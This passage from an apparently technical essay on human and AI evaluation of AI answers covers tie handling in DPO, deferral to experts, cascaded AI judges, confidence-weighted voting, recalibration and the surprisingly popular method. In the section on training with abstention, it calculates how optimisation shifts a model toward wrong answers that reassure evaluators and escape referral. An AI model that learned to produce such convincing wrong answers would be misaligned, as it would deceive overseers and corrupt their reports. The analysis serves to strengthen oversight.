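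Chen and colleagues used this formula, and a similar one by Davidson, in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Adding near-ties to the data for ordinary DPO made translations and summaries worse, because ordinary DPO treats one of two almost equal texts as the winner. Adding near-ties did not have this effect when DPO used the formulas that allow for ties. *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict how simulated environments such as mazes will behave, found little consistent difference between labeling ties 50% and leaving them out.

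Neither experiment included anyone who was unable to judge. Chen and colleagues' ties were pairs that an automatic measure or a trained model scored almost equally, and those in *RENEW* were pairs with exactly the same error. A tenant who cannot judge legal answers may press "tie" when one answer is correct and the other is disastrous. The formulas treat that tie as evidence that the two are close in quality and pull their scores together. *SoliReward* warns that wrongly treating a pair as a tie makes a reward model worse at telling good outputs from bad.

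Even in ordinary use, a tie doesn't reliably mean that two answers are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined websites where users compare two anonymous chatbots and may declare a draw. The difficulty and subjectivity of the question predicted draws better than the closeness of the chatbots' ratings did. Leaving draws out of the rating updates improved predictions of later results by 1% to 3%, even though those results still included draws. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "I can't tell" would take almost no effort to add, and they would keep an evaluator's inability to judge from being recorded as a judgment that the answers are equal.

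### Answers without a preference

Sometimes a comparison has no right answer, as when two replies to a greeting differ only in tone. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators often answer without having a preference. They draw on Converse's 1964 research on public opinion, which found that on some political issues, people's answers at one time were almost unrelated to their answers at another. Survey respondents without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the results change greatly when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

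Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking raters the same question twice and giving less weight to those who contradict themselves. In their analysis of two datasets of human ratings, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any raters will overturn some close votes, but a shift that large suggests the inconsistent raters leaned in one direction.

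They accept that not all ratings are like this, since people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their test detects only some of the evaluators who should have abstained. Someone who is guessing will probably give different answers on different days, but someone who is always swayed by a fluent style will be consistent, like Im's AI judge, which repeated 98% of its verdicts.

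### Letting past results decide who judges

Evaluator C will never refer a case, but a company with enough checked verdicts could do it for C. If the forty answers that C can't judge are all about tax, the company will see from the record that C's verdicts on tax are no better than chance, and can send those cases to an expert. The total cost falls from $2,300 to $1,100, the same as for A, even though C's confidence hasn't changed.

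Learning to defer automates the choice of which cases to refer. Madras and colleagues published a well-known version in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag another in 2020. Usually, a machine can either judge a case or hand it to a person. An algorithm is given the machine's verdict, the person's verdict and the correct answer for a set of past cases. It searches for the division of cases that gives the fewest total errors, counting the machine's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on those it hands over.

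Under Chow's rule with a fixed penalty for referral, the decision to refer a case depends only on how likely the first judge is to be wrong. Suppose a machine assigns a 70% probability to its answer in each of two cases, and people are right on 90% of cases like the first and 55% of cases like the second. Chow's rule would refer both cases or neither, while a system that has learned to defer would refer only the first.

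Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a simpler version at Google DeepMind that used only the AI's confidence. An AI rater and people recruited online judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models was accurate. The AI rater searched the web and gave 50 verdicts on each sentence. Its confidence was the share of those verdicts that agreed with the majority. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority vote of the human raters.

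| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% right | 60.5% right |
| People alone (majority vote) | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people on the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people on the 280 who saw search results and quotations | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the sentences where its confidence was low. The researchers chose the threshold from those that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

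Showing raters quotations from websites improved their accuracy when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they went along with its mistakes. After the raters had more practice, the accuracy of their individual verdicts without help rose from 75% to 83%, and the quotations no longer made a difference. A system that had learned from the earlier results would by then have been using outdated information about its raters.

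The study let the AI abstain from judging a sentence. Human raters could also abstain by choosing "Can't confidently assess", but the instructions asked them to avoid that option, and the researchers scored it as wrong. A third stage, in which specialists handled the sentences that both the AI and the raters were unsure about, might have removed more errors.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a follow-up by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, found much less benefit. It used questions on expert knowledge, long texts, factual accuracy and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, got 68.9% right, while the majority answer of human raters was right 49.9% of the time. The best way of dividing the questions between them reached 69.3%. The study was far too small to detect a gain of 0.4 points, so there may have been no gain.

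Dividing the questions perfectly between people and the AI would have raised accuracy to about 78%, because people were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of all the questions. But those questions couldn't be identified from the AI's confidence. On the tasks about spotting deception, its confidence didn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones at all. People were slightly more accurate than the AI on one of those tasks, about hidden agendas (83% against 82%), so they could have helped where the AI's confidence didn't show that help was needed. The participants were lay people, and experts might have added more.

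### AI judges that pass on uncertain cases

The second judge can also be an AI. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns only a verdict and its probability. When that probability was too low, the case went to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that costs 277 times as much per judgment. On 1,610 pairs of answers, JEV referred 31% to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two new sets of harder questions, JEV referred 74%, and the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy at about three-quarters of the cost.

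Referral works here because JEV's confidence is a fairly good guide to where it needs help. Where JEV was at least 90% sure, the two judges were about equally accurate (94.7% and 94.4%). On the remaining cases, GPT-6 was right 75% of the time and JEV 68%. Although GPT-6 was the better judge, it was more often highly confident when wrong. It was at least 90% sure in 25% to 41% of its mistakes about which answer was better, compared with 12% to 21% for JEV.

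The threshold needs testing on the work being judged. With about 100 labelled cases, choosing the threshold that looked best carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Requiring good results even after allowing for sampling error cut the risk to about 5%.

JEV's confidence was less useful when the worse answer was more elaborately written. Among pairs where JEV was at least 90% sure, its error rate was 1.5% when the better answer was the more elaborate one and 7.9% when the worse answer was. On free-standing answers with no source to check them against, JEV agreed with 53.5% of the human labels, barely above chance, with an average confidence of 91%, and its confidence didn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones. JEV resembled evaluator A on ordinary comparisons and evaluator C on these answers. Referring more of these answers to other judges would not have helped much,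 since the ones the researchers tried were also near chance.

Confident errors like these never reach the second judge, so somebody has to check a few confident verdicts at random. At $20 each, checks on C just about pay for themselves, because 23% of them save $100. A check on one of A's sixty confident verdicts saves only $5 on average. The company loses money on these checks overall, but without them it can't find out whether A has started to make confident errors the way C does.

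### Training on cases that evaluators may skip

Abstention also changes which wrong answers a language model learns to give. Suppose evaluators doubt half of the model's wrong answers and refer those to an expert, who rejects them all. The other half reassure evaluators, who approve 90% of them. The average reward is then 0 for the doubted answers and 0.9 for the reassuring ones. Under the optimisation formula in the section on training, with β at 3, the reassuring answers will grow from 50% to 94% of the wrong answers. Evaluators will refer 6% of the wrong answers instead of half, and a company that tracked the number of referrals could mistake the decline for progress.

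This is a calculation, not an experimental result. The nearest evidence is Wen and colleagues' study, in which training made people more confident in their false approvals, but the evaluators in that study had no expert to refer cases to. JEV's results at least show that some answers fool a judge without lowering its confidence.

If the company gives a middling reward to answers that evaluators skip, a wrong answer that they would have rejected scores higher if it is too obscure to judge. If skipped answers get no reward, the model learns to avoid correct answers that are hard to check, perhaps including those people most need from an AI. Basing the reward for referred answers on the expert's verdict avoids both problems, but it can't correct the reward for a wrong answer that nobody doubted.

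## Combining several evaluators by confidence

An answer that one evaluator can't judge may be easy for another to judge. A company that shows each answer to several people can use their confidence to decide whose verdict counts most, without knowing in advance who the expert is. A property lawyer's verdict should then outweigh those of several tenants, provided the lawyer reports more confidence than they do and a given level of confidence means roughly the same thing whoever reports it.

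### The log-odds rule

Suppose that, before anyone looks at it, an answer is as likely to be correct as wrong. An evaluator then calls it correct, and has a probability p of being right. That verdict multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 at 60% and 19 at 95%. If evaluators make their mistakes independently of one another, the factors for several evaluators multiply. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so each vote gets

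weight = ln(p/(1 − p))

with a plus sign for "correct" and a minus sign for "wrong". The group accepts the answer if the total is above zero. A 50% guess weighs nothing, a vote at 60% weighs 0.41 and a vote at 95% weighs 2.94.

Suppose two evaluators say "correct" with 60% confidence and a third says "wrong" with 95% confidence. A majority vote would accept the answer. The weighted total is about −2.1, so the group rejects it, with an 89% chance that it is wrong. It would take eight votes at 60% to outweigh the one at 95%.

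Suppose the third evaluator is right only 60% of the time when they claim 95% confidence. Their vote should then also weigh 0.41, which brings the total to +0.41 and gives the answer a 60% chance of being correct. The group rejected it because one person overstated their confidence, which would have given them no extra influence in a plain vote. Under the log-odds rule, a report of 99.9% has a weight of 6.9 and a report of 100% has infinite weight, so one sincere but mistaken evaluator can overrule everyone else.

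Even perfectly honest and calibrated reports can mislead the rule if they all include the same background knowledge. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and three evaluators who know nothing else about its answer each report a 75% chance that it is correct. Multiplying their odds gives 27 to 1, or 96%, although nobody has examined anything. To avoid this, count only how far each report moves from the shared starting point:

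group log-odds = L₀ + Σ (Lᵢ − L₀)

Here L₀ is the log-odds of the AI's usual accuracy, and Lᵢ is the log-odds of evaluator i's report that the answer is correct. The three reports then leave the result unchanged at 75%.

Independence is harder to ensure. If two evaluators ask the same chatbot and both report 95%, the rule gives 99.7%, though both are repeating one opinion. *Asynchrony rescues statistically optimal group decisions from information cascades through emergent leaders*, which measures confidence with the same log-odds, calls such updating naive because it ignores correlations between people.

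Bowman and colleagues combined their participants' answers in nearly this way in 2022. They assigned each participant's stated confidence to the option that participant chose and split the remaining probability equally among the other three. They multiplied the participants' probabilities for each option and chose the option with the highest product. They counted "certain" as 99% so that no participant could rule out an option alone.

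For participants with AI help, the vote raised accuracy from 75% to 78% on the MMLU exam questions and from 77% to 86% on the QuALITY stories, but it made calibration worse. The vote reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions and was right on 81% of those. On QuALITY, it reached 99% on 89 questions and was right on 88% of those. At that confidence, it should have made about one mistake in each set, but it made about 16 on MMLU and 11 on QuALITY. The participants were individually overconfident on MMLU, and all of them had questioned the same assistant, so the multiplication probably counted some of the assistant's mistakes several times.

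### Pairs who share their confidence

People can weigh one another's confidence without a formula, at least in simple tasks. In the experiments in *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010), two people each watched two brief displays of striped patches and decided which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. When they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision.

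If s₁ and s₂ are the two people's sensitivities to contrast, the model that best fitted the results was

sensitivity of the pair = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

In this model, the pair follows whoever had the stronger impression, measured against that person's own usual noise. Two equally good observers should do 41% better together than either alone. If one of them sees nothing, the pair should do 29% worse than the other would alone, because even a person who sees nothing sometimes has the stronger impression, and the pair then follows it. The pair should do better than its stronger member only if the weaker one is more than about 41% as sensitive.

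In the first experiment, the partners in each of the 15 pairs had similar sensitivities, and the pairs did better than their more sensitive members did alone. In the second, the researchers added noise to one person's display on some trials, and the benefit disappeared. When the weaker observer's sensitivity was below about 40% of the stronger one's, most pairs did worse than the stronger observer alone. The person with the noisy display had not been told about it and so had no particular reason to hold back, which is close to the situation of an evaluator who has moved outside their competence without noticing.

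Bahrami and colleagues also found that pairs who could talk did better than their better member alone, even if they never learned the right answers. Pairs who learned the right answers but could exchange only their choices did not. This is encouraging for companies, whose evaluators seldom get feedback, but people may be better at sensing how clearly they saw a patch than how well they understand a statute.

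A computer can get the same benefit by combining answers from people who never meet. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) had 38 students do a similar task alone and rate their confidence. He rescaled each student's ratings to the same average and spread, so that habitually confident students would not dominate. He then paired the students for the analysis and took the more confident student's answer to each question. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better student in each pair, and the method beat the better student in 18 of the 19 pairs. Taking the most confident answer out of three raised accuracy to 71.9%.

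*Does interaction matter?* found that following the more confident answer was as accurate as discussion for pairs of nearly equal reliability but less accurate for unequal pairs. People who talked took into account how credible their partner's confidence was. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes a study by Fusaroli and colleagues in which pairs gradually came to express confidence in the same words, and the pairs who did so most gained the most accuracy. Evaluators who work alone have no chance to agree on what "fairly sure" means, so the company has to put their reports of confidence on a common scale.

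### Recalibrating each evaluator

One way to translate them is the linear-in-log-odds formula. Let q be an evaluator's reported probability that an answer is correct and f the corrected probability. Then

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α × ln(q/(1 − q)) + β

The slope α corrects overconfidence or underconfidence. With α at 0.5 and β at 0, a report of 95% becomes 81% and a report of 5% becomes 19%. The third evaluator in the earlier example, whose 95% should have been 60%, needs an α of about 0.14. The constant β corrects a bias towards one verdict, and is negative for an evaluator who approves too readily. With α at 0.5 and β at −1, a report of 80% becomes 42%, which changes an approval into a rejection.

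To find α and β, the company needs the evaluator's reports on answers whose correctness it already knows. It then fits a logistic regression, which finds the values of α and β that make those known results most probable. An evaluator whose reports carry no information gets an α near zero, so their reports have almost no effect on the vote. An evaluator who is wrong more often than right gets a negative α, which reverses their reports.

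Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, tested this on images of white blood cells, half of them cancerous. In the first experiment, 360 novices each gave probabilities for 120 images, 20 of which were used to fit the formula. The novices were badly overconfident. Only 68% of the cells they gave a 100% chance of being cancerous were cancerous, and so were 28% of the cells they gave a chance near zero. The second experiment used people from DiagnosUs, a platform for labelling medical images, many of whose users are medical students.

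The researchers averaged everyone's probabilities for each image and labeled the cell cancerous if the average was above 50%. They then trained image classifiers on these yes-or-no labels and tested the classifiers on new images.

| Judgments per image | Labels right, raw → recalibrated | Classifier right, raw → recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, 5 | 74% → 78% | 81% → 85% |
| Novices, 9 | 77% → 81% | 83% → 86% |
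| Novices, all (74 on average) | 82% → 85% | 86% → 87% |
| DiagnosUs, 5 | 80% → 84% | 83% → 90% |
| DiagnosUs, 9 | 83% → 89% | 84% → 93% |
| DiagnosUs, all (52 on average) | 88% → 97% | 89% → 96% |

On DiagnosUs, a classifier trained on five recalibrated judgments per image did as well as one trained on all the raw judgments. The raw probabilities gave no advantage over yes-or-no answers from another group on the platform, whose majority vote was also right on 88% of the images. Confidence reports helped only after the researchers recalibrated them.

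Recalibration left individual accuracy almost unchanged, at about 65% for the novices and 68% on DiagnosUs. The groups improved because overconfident people's estimates moved towards 50% and so had less effect on the average. Some of the gain on DiagnosUs also came from correcting a bias, shared by many participants, towards labelling cells cancerous. Before recalibration, the group correctly labelled every cancerous cell but only 77% of the healthy ones. Afterwards, it correctly labelled 99% of the cancerous cells and 94% of the healthy ones. Epping and colleagues suggest that people with medical training would rather raise a false alarm than miss a cancer.

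The formula needed few known answers. For the novices, the group's accuracy was 82.6% when each person's correction was based on two images with known answers, 84.8% with six and 85.2% with ten. Six images are too few to measure one person's calibration well, but the errors in many people's corrections partly cancel. The size of the gain may not carry over to other work, because the researchers chose to focus on correcting individuals after seeing how well it worked, and both experiments used the same images.

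In the running example, recalibration lowers the weight of evaluator C's constant 95% confidence from 2.94 to 1.21, so C can no longer cancel out A's well-founded 95%. But on the forty answers that neither can judge, A reports 50% and C's vote still counts, although it is no more accurate than a coin toss.

### Rare errors

Recalibrating individuals can appear to make results worse when one of the two verdicts is rarely right. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) ran another experiment on DiagnosUs with 290 people, in which only 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. People also saw images with feedback. When 20% of those were also cancerous, individuals missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. After individual recalibration, they missed about 60%.

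Averaging nine recalibrated judgments hardly helped, and the group still missed about 55%. When the researchers applied the formula again, this time to the group's averages, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. A vote based on nine yes-or-no answers missed 28%.

The rule for shared background knowledge may explain why the second correction mattered so much. Suppose nine people each give a well-calibrated 35% chance that a cell is cancerous. The average is 35%, so the group calls the cell healthy. But everyone started from 20%, and all nine saw something that raised their estimate. If their impressions were independent, the corrected log-odds rule would put the chance of cancer above 99%. Real impressions overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it can easily exceed 50%. In one set of labels, about three-quarters of the cells with averages between 29% and 43% were cancerous.

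The same problem will arise for people who evaluate a good AI, because its wrong answers are rare. If 95% of answers are correct, a calibrated evaluator with a modest suspicion about one should still report that it is probably correct, and so should eight others with the same suspicion. A company that averages their reports and rejects anything below 50% will miss errors that several evaluators suspected. It needs to recalibrate the combined score on answers already known to be right or wrong, mixed in roughly the same proportions as in the real work.

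Epping and colleagues also tried making half of the feedback images cancerous. People then missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms, so their errors became more evenly balanced. A company could similarly include more wrong answers among its test items, though it would have to account for the different mix when estimating how accurate evaluators' confident approvals are.

A classifier can also learn directly from the group's probabilities, used as soft labels. *Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems* reports that classifiers trained on recalibrated soft labels were more accurate and closer to experts' judgments, but there was a trade-off between matching human uncertainty and being well calibrated. Such training made the classifier in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cautious, because it had learned how unsure people were about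 each cell but was right far more often than they were.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

A company that has no known answers to check its evaluators against can estimate each evaluator's reliability from how often that evaluator agrees with the others. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, for cases where several doctors examine the same patients. It can also be used with verdicts of "correct" and "wrong".

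1. Give each answer a provisional probability of being correct, such as the share of evaluators who approved it.
2. Treat those probabilities as true, and estimate how often each evaluator approves correct answers (a) and wrong ones (b), as well as the overall share of correct answers.
3. Recalculate the probability for each answer. An approval now adds ln(a/b) to the log-odds and a rejection adds ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), starting from the log-odds of the overall share.
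4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose half of the answers are correct. A careful evaluator approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, while two lenient evaluators each approve 95% of correct answers and 85% of wrong ones. The careful evaluator rejects an answer that the other two approve. The rejection adds −2.08 to the log-odds that the answer is correct, and each approval adds only 0.11, so the chance that it is correct is about 14%, even though two of the three evaluators approved it. In the next round, the careful evaluator gets more credit for rejecting the answer, and the lenient ones get less for approving it.

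The method handles leniency well and needs no confidence reports, but it needs several evaluators per answer and enough answers per evaluator to estimate two rates. It also assumes that evaluators' errors are independent and that most evaluators are right more often than not. The second assumption is necessary because the same pattern of agreement would appear if everyone's reliability were reversed and every label were the opposite of the truth.

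The assumption can make the best evaluator look like the worst. Suppose four lay people and a lawyer judge 100 answers. Fifty are correct, twenty are plainly wrong, and thirty are wrong in a way that only the lawyer notices. The lawyer judges all 100 correctly. The lay people judge the first seventy correctly and approve the other thirty. The majority therefore approves eighty answers, and the lawyer seems to have wrongly rejected thirty of them. The method estimates that the lay people are always right and the lawyer is right 70% of the time. Further rounds of the calculation don't correct these estimates. A few known answers of the difficult kind would expose the mistake, if the company had them and kept their labels fixed during the calculation.

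*Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers' Self-reported Confidence Scores* (Oyama, Baba and colleagues, 2013) extended the method to include confidence. The extended method estimates how each worker's confidence reports differ between right and wrong verdicts, and infers the true labels at the same time. If a worker says "sure" on 60% of right verdicts and 10% of wrong ones, a "sure" from that worker multiplies the odds that the verdict is right by six. It barely changes the odds when it comes from someone who says it on 90% of right verdicts and 85% of wrong ones. In tests on image labelling and two-option questions, Oyama and colleagues found that including these reports could make the combined labels more accurate. The company wouldn't need the known answers that the linear-in-log-odds formula requires, but like the original method, this one relies on the group's own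 consensus, which it also uses to estimate what confidence means.

### When most people make the same mistake

Weighting by confidence helps if the people who are right tend to be surer than those who are wrong. Koriat's theory predicts that on questions that mislead most people, those who are wrong will tend to be surer, because people are more confident in popular answers. In his example, the more confident of two people who disagree is more likely to be right about whether Oslo or Copenhagen is the capital of Norway, but more likely to be wrong about whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia.

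Koriat tested this with people who judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. He deliberately included pairs that most people get wrong.

| | Pairs most people got right | Pairs most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Better member alone | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| More confident member's answer | 85.9% | 19.9% |

On the misleading questions, following the more confident person was less accurate than relying on the weaker member of the pair, who was right 25.2% of the time. Taking the less confident person's answer would have been the most accurate, at 31.9%. But nobody can use that rule without knowing which questions are misleading, and someone who knew that would have little need for the pair's answers.

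These figures imply that following the more confident person helps as long as misleading questions make up less than about a third of the total. Most sets of questions probably meet that condition, and Koriat recommends the method for them. The method is riskier in AI training, because optimisation can make a model produce more of whatever misleads its evaluators.

Majority voting fails on such questions too, as in the earlier example of 25 evaluators who all approve a convincing answer. Epping and colleagues found that when only 10% of cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of the cancerous ones on average, and groups of seven missed a larger share than individuals. Confidence weighting worsens this problem by making the mistaken majority look better informed. If eight people choose Sydney at 75% and two choose Canberra at 65%, the log-odds rule gives Sydney a probability above 99.9%.

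Recalibration can repair some shared errors. On DiagnosUs, judgments leaned the same way across many cells, so a single correction could shift all of them. But misleading questions would need a negative α, while ordinary questions would need a positive one. An evaluator's α is estimated from both kinds together, so if most test items are ordinary, it will be positive and the wrong answers to misleading questions will remain.

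### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Prelec and colleagues proposed a way to find the right answer even when most people are wrong. *Improving Crowdsourcing-Based Image Classification Through Expanded Input Elicitation and Machine Learning* describes the method, in which people give their own answer and predict what others will answer, and the answer that is more popular than predicted is chosen.

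The idea is that people who know the right answer often also know why others will get it wrong. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can guess that many people will say Sydney, while someone who believes it is Sydney has less reason to expect disagreement. Both groups therefore expect many votes for Sydney, so Canberra gets more votes than predicted.

Suppose a chatbot's legal answers are right 80% of the time. Evaluators approve 95% of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones, and they know all these rates. An evaluator who approves an answer should think it 84% likely to be correct, and one who rejects it should still think it 40% likely. Each can predict what share of the others will approve by averaging 95% and 70%, weighted by the probabilities that the answer is correct and that it is wrong. Those who approve would predict 91%, and those who reject would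 predict 80%.

| | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators who approve | 95% | 70% |
| Average prediction | 91% | 88% |
| More popular than predicted | Approval | Rejection |

A majority vote would accept the wrong answer. So would the simple log-odds rule, because the many who approve are 84% sure and the few who reject are only 60% sure. The surprisingly popular method gets both cases right. Nobody is certain which case they are in, so everyone predicts that between 70% and 95% will approve. The actual share is therefore below the average prediction if the answer is wrong and above it if the answer is correct. Removing the shared 80% from everyone's reports would also correct the log-odds rule here, but the surprisingly popular method works even if the company doesn't know that figure.

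The method needs many evaluators. In this example, it works almost perfectly with 100, wrongly rejecting about 3% of correct answers. With nine, it approves an answer only if all nine evaluators do, because even eight approvals fall short of the prediction. It then rejects 37% of correct answers, and its overall error rate is about 30%, compared with about 18% for a majority vote. Yet Epping and colleagues note that medical labelling projects rarely collect more than ten judgments per image.

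The method also needs people who can predict others' answers fairly well. Where nearly everyone agrees, small errors in prediction can decide the result. If 6% of evaluators reject a correct answer because of some odd belief, and the average prediction was that 4% would, the method returns their wrong answer. Experts who have forgotten what lay people don't know may wrongly expect them to agree, and then the right answer no longer gets more votes than predicted, which is how the method would have identified it.

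At least some of the evaluators must also have information that the others lack. If a group of tenants includes no lawyer and a wrong answer about a lease convinces all of them, each tenant approves it and expects the others to approve it too.
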